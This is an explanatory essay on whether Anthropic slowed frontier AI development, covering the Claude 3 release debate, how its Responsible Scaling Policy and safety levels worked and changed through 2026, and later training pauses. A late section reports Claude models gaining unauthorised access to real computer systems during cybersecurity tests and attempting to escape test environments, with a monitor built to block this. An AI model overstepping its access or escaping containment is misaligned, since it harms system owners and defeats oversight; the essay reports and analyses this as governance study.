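Some people thought releasing the model was right regardless. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that investors would put less money into OpenAI if it had strong competitors, because it could not charge as much and the winner would be uncertain. On this view, a second company at the frontier slows the race. A commenter in the Claude 3 discussion doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise money. Others replied that the complaint was mainly about honesty, and that a harmless release could still break a promise.

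### Anthropic's later answers

Three months after Claude 3 came out, the piece *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* still criticized Anthropic for not clarifying what it had committed to. The company does not seem to have publicly addressed Moskovitz's account since. But a forum user later reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the user, Anthropic said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when released.

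Amodei gave a more specific account of 2022 on the podcast in 2026. He called the advantage that Anthropic gave up by withholding the first Claude a "one-time overhang", which suggests that he saw the decision to withhold it as a response to unusual circumstances and not as a rule for later models.

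## Whether the Responsible Scaling Policy amounted to slowing

In the RSP, Anthropic promised to stop training under certain conditions, which is the closest it came to offering a pause during the six months. The value of that promise depends on how likely those conditions were to arise and how easily Anthropic could change its mind.

### How version 1.0 worked

The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning cases where an AI model directly causes harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs.

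| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to help much or no better than a search engine | Basic security, training to refuse harmful requests, regular tests for ASL-3 abilities |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to breach; no release until expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help |
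| ASL-4 and above | Left for Anthropic to define before it trained an ASL-3 model | Also left for later |

The safeguards came in two sets. Containment measures addressed the dangers of merely having the model, chiefly theft, and Anthropic had to put them in place before training an ASL-3 model. Deployment measures had to be ready before anybody used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause.

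### A training run under the policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to test for the next level's dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, even during a training run, and every three months regardless. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that an equally good model would have needed without any improvements in technique. A company that doubled its efficiency would therefore reach the next test after half as much actual computation. FLI's suggested proxy, plain training compute, doesn't account for such gains.

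Anthropic also intended the tests to trigger early. A model that only just triggered them should still have needed six times as much effective compute to reach the level that really worried the company.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model passed its last test at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, so that the next test is due at 1.6 × 10²⁵:

1. The first warning signs would appear at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the real danger level at about 3 × 10²⁵.
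2. The run passes 5 × 10²⁴ between tests, and nobody notices.
3. At 1.6 × 10²⁵ the tests go off. The model is 3.2 times past the warning point, but its effective compute would have to grow by another factor of 1.9 to reach the danger level.
4. If the ASL-3 containment measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues. If not, it stops.

In the worst case, the warning signs appear just after the test at 4 × 10²⁴. The danger level is then six times higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵, and the next test is four times higher, at 1.6 × 10²⁵, which leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests, which can take a long time.

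After stopping training, Anthropic would investigate whether the model was really close to ASL-3. If the tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close, training would have to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it, and senior executives would consider deleting it.

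The scheme depended on the factor of six, which nobody knew how to measure well. If the true buffer had been a factor of three, a run could have crossed the danger level before the next test. In an October 2024 self-review, kept on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It had also finished a round of tests three days late, which hardly matters by comparison. Anthropic then dropped the fixed factor from the policy and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

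### What changed in September 2023

The policy made almost no immediate difference to what Anthropic built or sold. The company rated Claude 2 as ASL-2. It had already tested a similar model for biological risks and, with the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, for the ability to act autonomously. The model fell below ASL-3 in both tests. The ASL-2 safeguards overlapped heavily with voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July. In its launch post, Anthropic told customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products".

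Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation of models would reach ASL-3, and predicted that the policy's requirements would become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. But six months later it released even Claude 3 Opus as an ASL-2 model. It first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, and had them ready in time, so it did not have to stop then either.

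Preparing those safeguards may have slowed Anthropic a little, since engineers who work on security are not making models more capable. The company later counted the pressure to prepare safeguards among the policy's successes. No public data shows how much work the policy diverted in 2023.

### The policy and the letter compared

| | FLI's letter | RSP version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None: stop at once above the GPT-4 limit | Tests show a model nearing the next level before the safeguards are ready |
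| Length | At least six months | Until the safeguards are ready |
| Who decides | The laboratories jointly, or governments if they fail to agree | Anthropic |
| Outside checking | A "public and verifiable" pause | Anthropic publishes test results where possible; no compulsory audit |
| Other laboratories | All key actors take part | Anthropic acts alone and hopes that others will copy it |

The pause letter and the RSP differ most in what would trigger a stop. FLI treated the arrival of GPT-4 as sufficient reason, while Anthropic wanted evidence of particular dangerous abilities first. A company could follow the RSP and still train a model far more powerful than GPT-4, as long as the model did not help people build weapons or act dangerously on its own. The policy was therefore no substitute for a pause to anyone who thought AI development should stop at GPT-4's level.

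The RSP was potentially stricter than the pause letter about how long a pause would last, because Anthropic would have had to wait years if the safeguards took years. It was also stricter in one respect about rivals, because Anthropic promised to stop even if nobody else did.

Anthropic delivered less outside checking than it had suggested in the spring. *Core Views* described a plan to let an independent organisation evaluate both the capabilities and the safety of Anthropic's models. None of the eight procedural commitments in Version 1.0 of the policy assigns an outsider to check that Anthropic complies. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was to report every quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

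### Where the policy came from

FLI's letter probably did not cause the RSP. *Core Views*, published before the letter, said that Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic credited the RSP's general framework to ARC Evals, the part of the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and to the centre's founder, Paul Christiano. It also cited policy proposals emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Its announcement did not mention the letter.

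The letter could still have made Anthropic act sooner, or made governments more interested in such policies. There is no direct evidence of either, and given the earlier plan, the timing alone proves little.

### The debate in the autumn of 2023

The best-known defence of RSPs is *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 forum post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. He argued that a pause needs a clear condition for ending it. After a six-month pause, a laboratory may know no more about safety than before, and will probably resume anyway. Under an RSP, it resumes only when it has met the stated requirements. Hubinger also thought governments could more easily turn such conditions into law than impose an open-ended halt.

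Simeon Campos, who runs the AI risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, took the opposite view that month in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He compared the policies with practice in other industries, where a company first decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that it has stayed below that level. He argued that Anthropic had not stated an acceptable level and had left its most important terms vague.

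Version 1.0 largely supports Campos on misuse. A model reached ASL-3 if it would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, and Anthropic gave no figure for what counted as substantial. The autonomy threshold was much more precise, since a model reached it by succeeding on half of a listed set of tasks. In October 2024, however, Anthropic kept the vaguer misuse threshold but downgraded the autonomy one to a checkpoint that would only prompt further testing, because it no longer believed that such abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards.

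Critics also complained that Anthropic could take the promise back. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, and no outsider had a veto. Anthropic also said it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. That exception was much narrower than the board's ordinary power to amend the policy. The main protection was that Anthropic had to publish any change before acting on it, so it could not quietly abandon the promise without breaking the policy.

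Hubinger's argument works only if the conditions stay in place when they become expensive, and in 2023 nobody could know whether they would.

### How long the promise lasted

Anthropic kept the central promise through several revisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic had dropped or narrowed some of the supporting commitments. In March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped its commitment to define each new safety level before training models at the one below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security had to withstand, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risk. But it had also added thresholds, including one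 for AI that could greatly speed up AI research.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

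Anthropic now commits to delaying in only two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk. It will then delay until it matches their level of safety. In version 3.0 of the policy, "highly capable" meant roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

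Neither situation covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worried FLI in 2023. Anthropic has not promised to pause in such a race, though it made explicit in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it would be free to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July and the latest version found, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

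*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment as one to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can fairly answer that it had called the policy an early iteration from the beginning. But the policy's defenders in 2023 had presented it as a form of pause, and Anthropic removed the unconditional part of the promise to stop.

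The unilateral promise to pause lasted 29 months, and there is no public sign that it ever stopped a training run. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of the policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others pressed on, had not yet arisen. So nobody saw Anthropic keep the promise when doing so would have seriously hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew it partly because of competition, which a promise to pause has to withstand. This doesn't prove that the promise was insincere in 2023.

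### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic came closer to FLI's original proposal in June 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had argued for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models, because AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for such an agreement. It would require leading laboratories to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, much as FLI had asked in 2023. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the proposal gave few specifics and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down.

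Anthropic did interrupt some training and testing that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the company had then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause. For several weeks the company stopped using the higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on unreleased models. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models, and briefly suspended its own. It used the time to build a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and to strengthen the barriers around the tests. By 31 August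 most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Anthropic did not report stopping pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

These pauses came in response to accidents, and Anthropic did not attribute them to any threshold in the RSP. That fits Aguirre's complaint that companies keep experimenting until the danger is obvious. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

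The episode also shows how little outsiders can see. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic had almost certainly stopped some of its own training by then, but it didn't say so publicly until 31 August. It could likewise have held back a training run in 2023 without telling anyone. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the missing evidence, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic held one back.

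In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This looks more like what FLI had wanted. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a little under a quarter of the minimum FLI had asked for.

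He proposed laws to go with it that would let governments block dangerous training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

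Anthropic followed the logic of the 2023 policy in the November delay. It set a standard, judged that it had fallen short and postponed the run. This gives some support to Hubinger's view that a company might act on such conditions, even though the RSP no longer required Anthropic to do so. Anthropic's chief executive announced the 2026 delay, the safety reason for it and its approximate length. No comparable announcement exists for Claude 3 or any other model in 2023, which suggests that Anthropic did not postpone a large run for safety that year, though it was then under less public pressure to announce one.

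Commentators disagree about how much the delay slowed Anthropic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thought this slightly too low. Under StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and chips for later stages of their training. Another thought that somebody inside the company would reveal it if the pause were a sham.

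The commenter's question also makes 2023 hard to judge, because a planned gap between training runs looks like restraint from outside. External evaluators might now be able to tell the difference. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the successor to ARC Evals, and other organisations access to its models much like an employee's. ARC Evals advised Anthropic on the policy in 2023, but version 1.0 gave it no such role in checking what the company trained.
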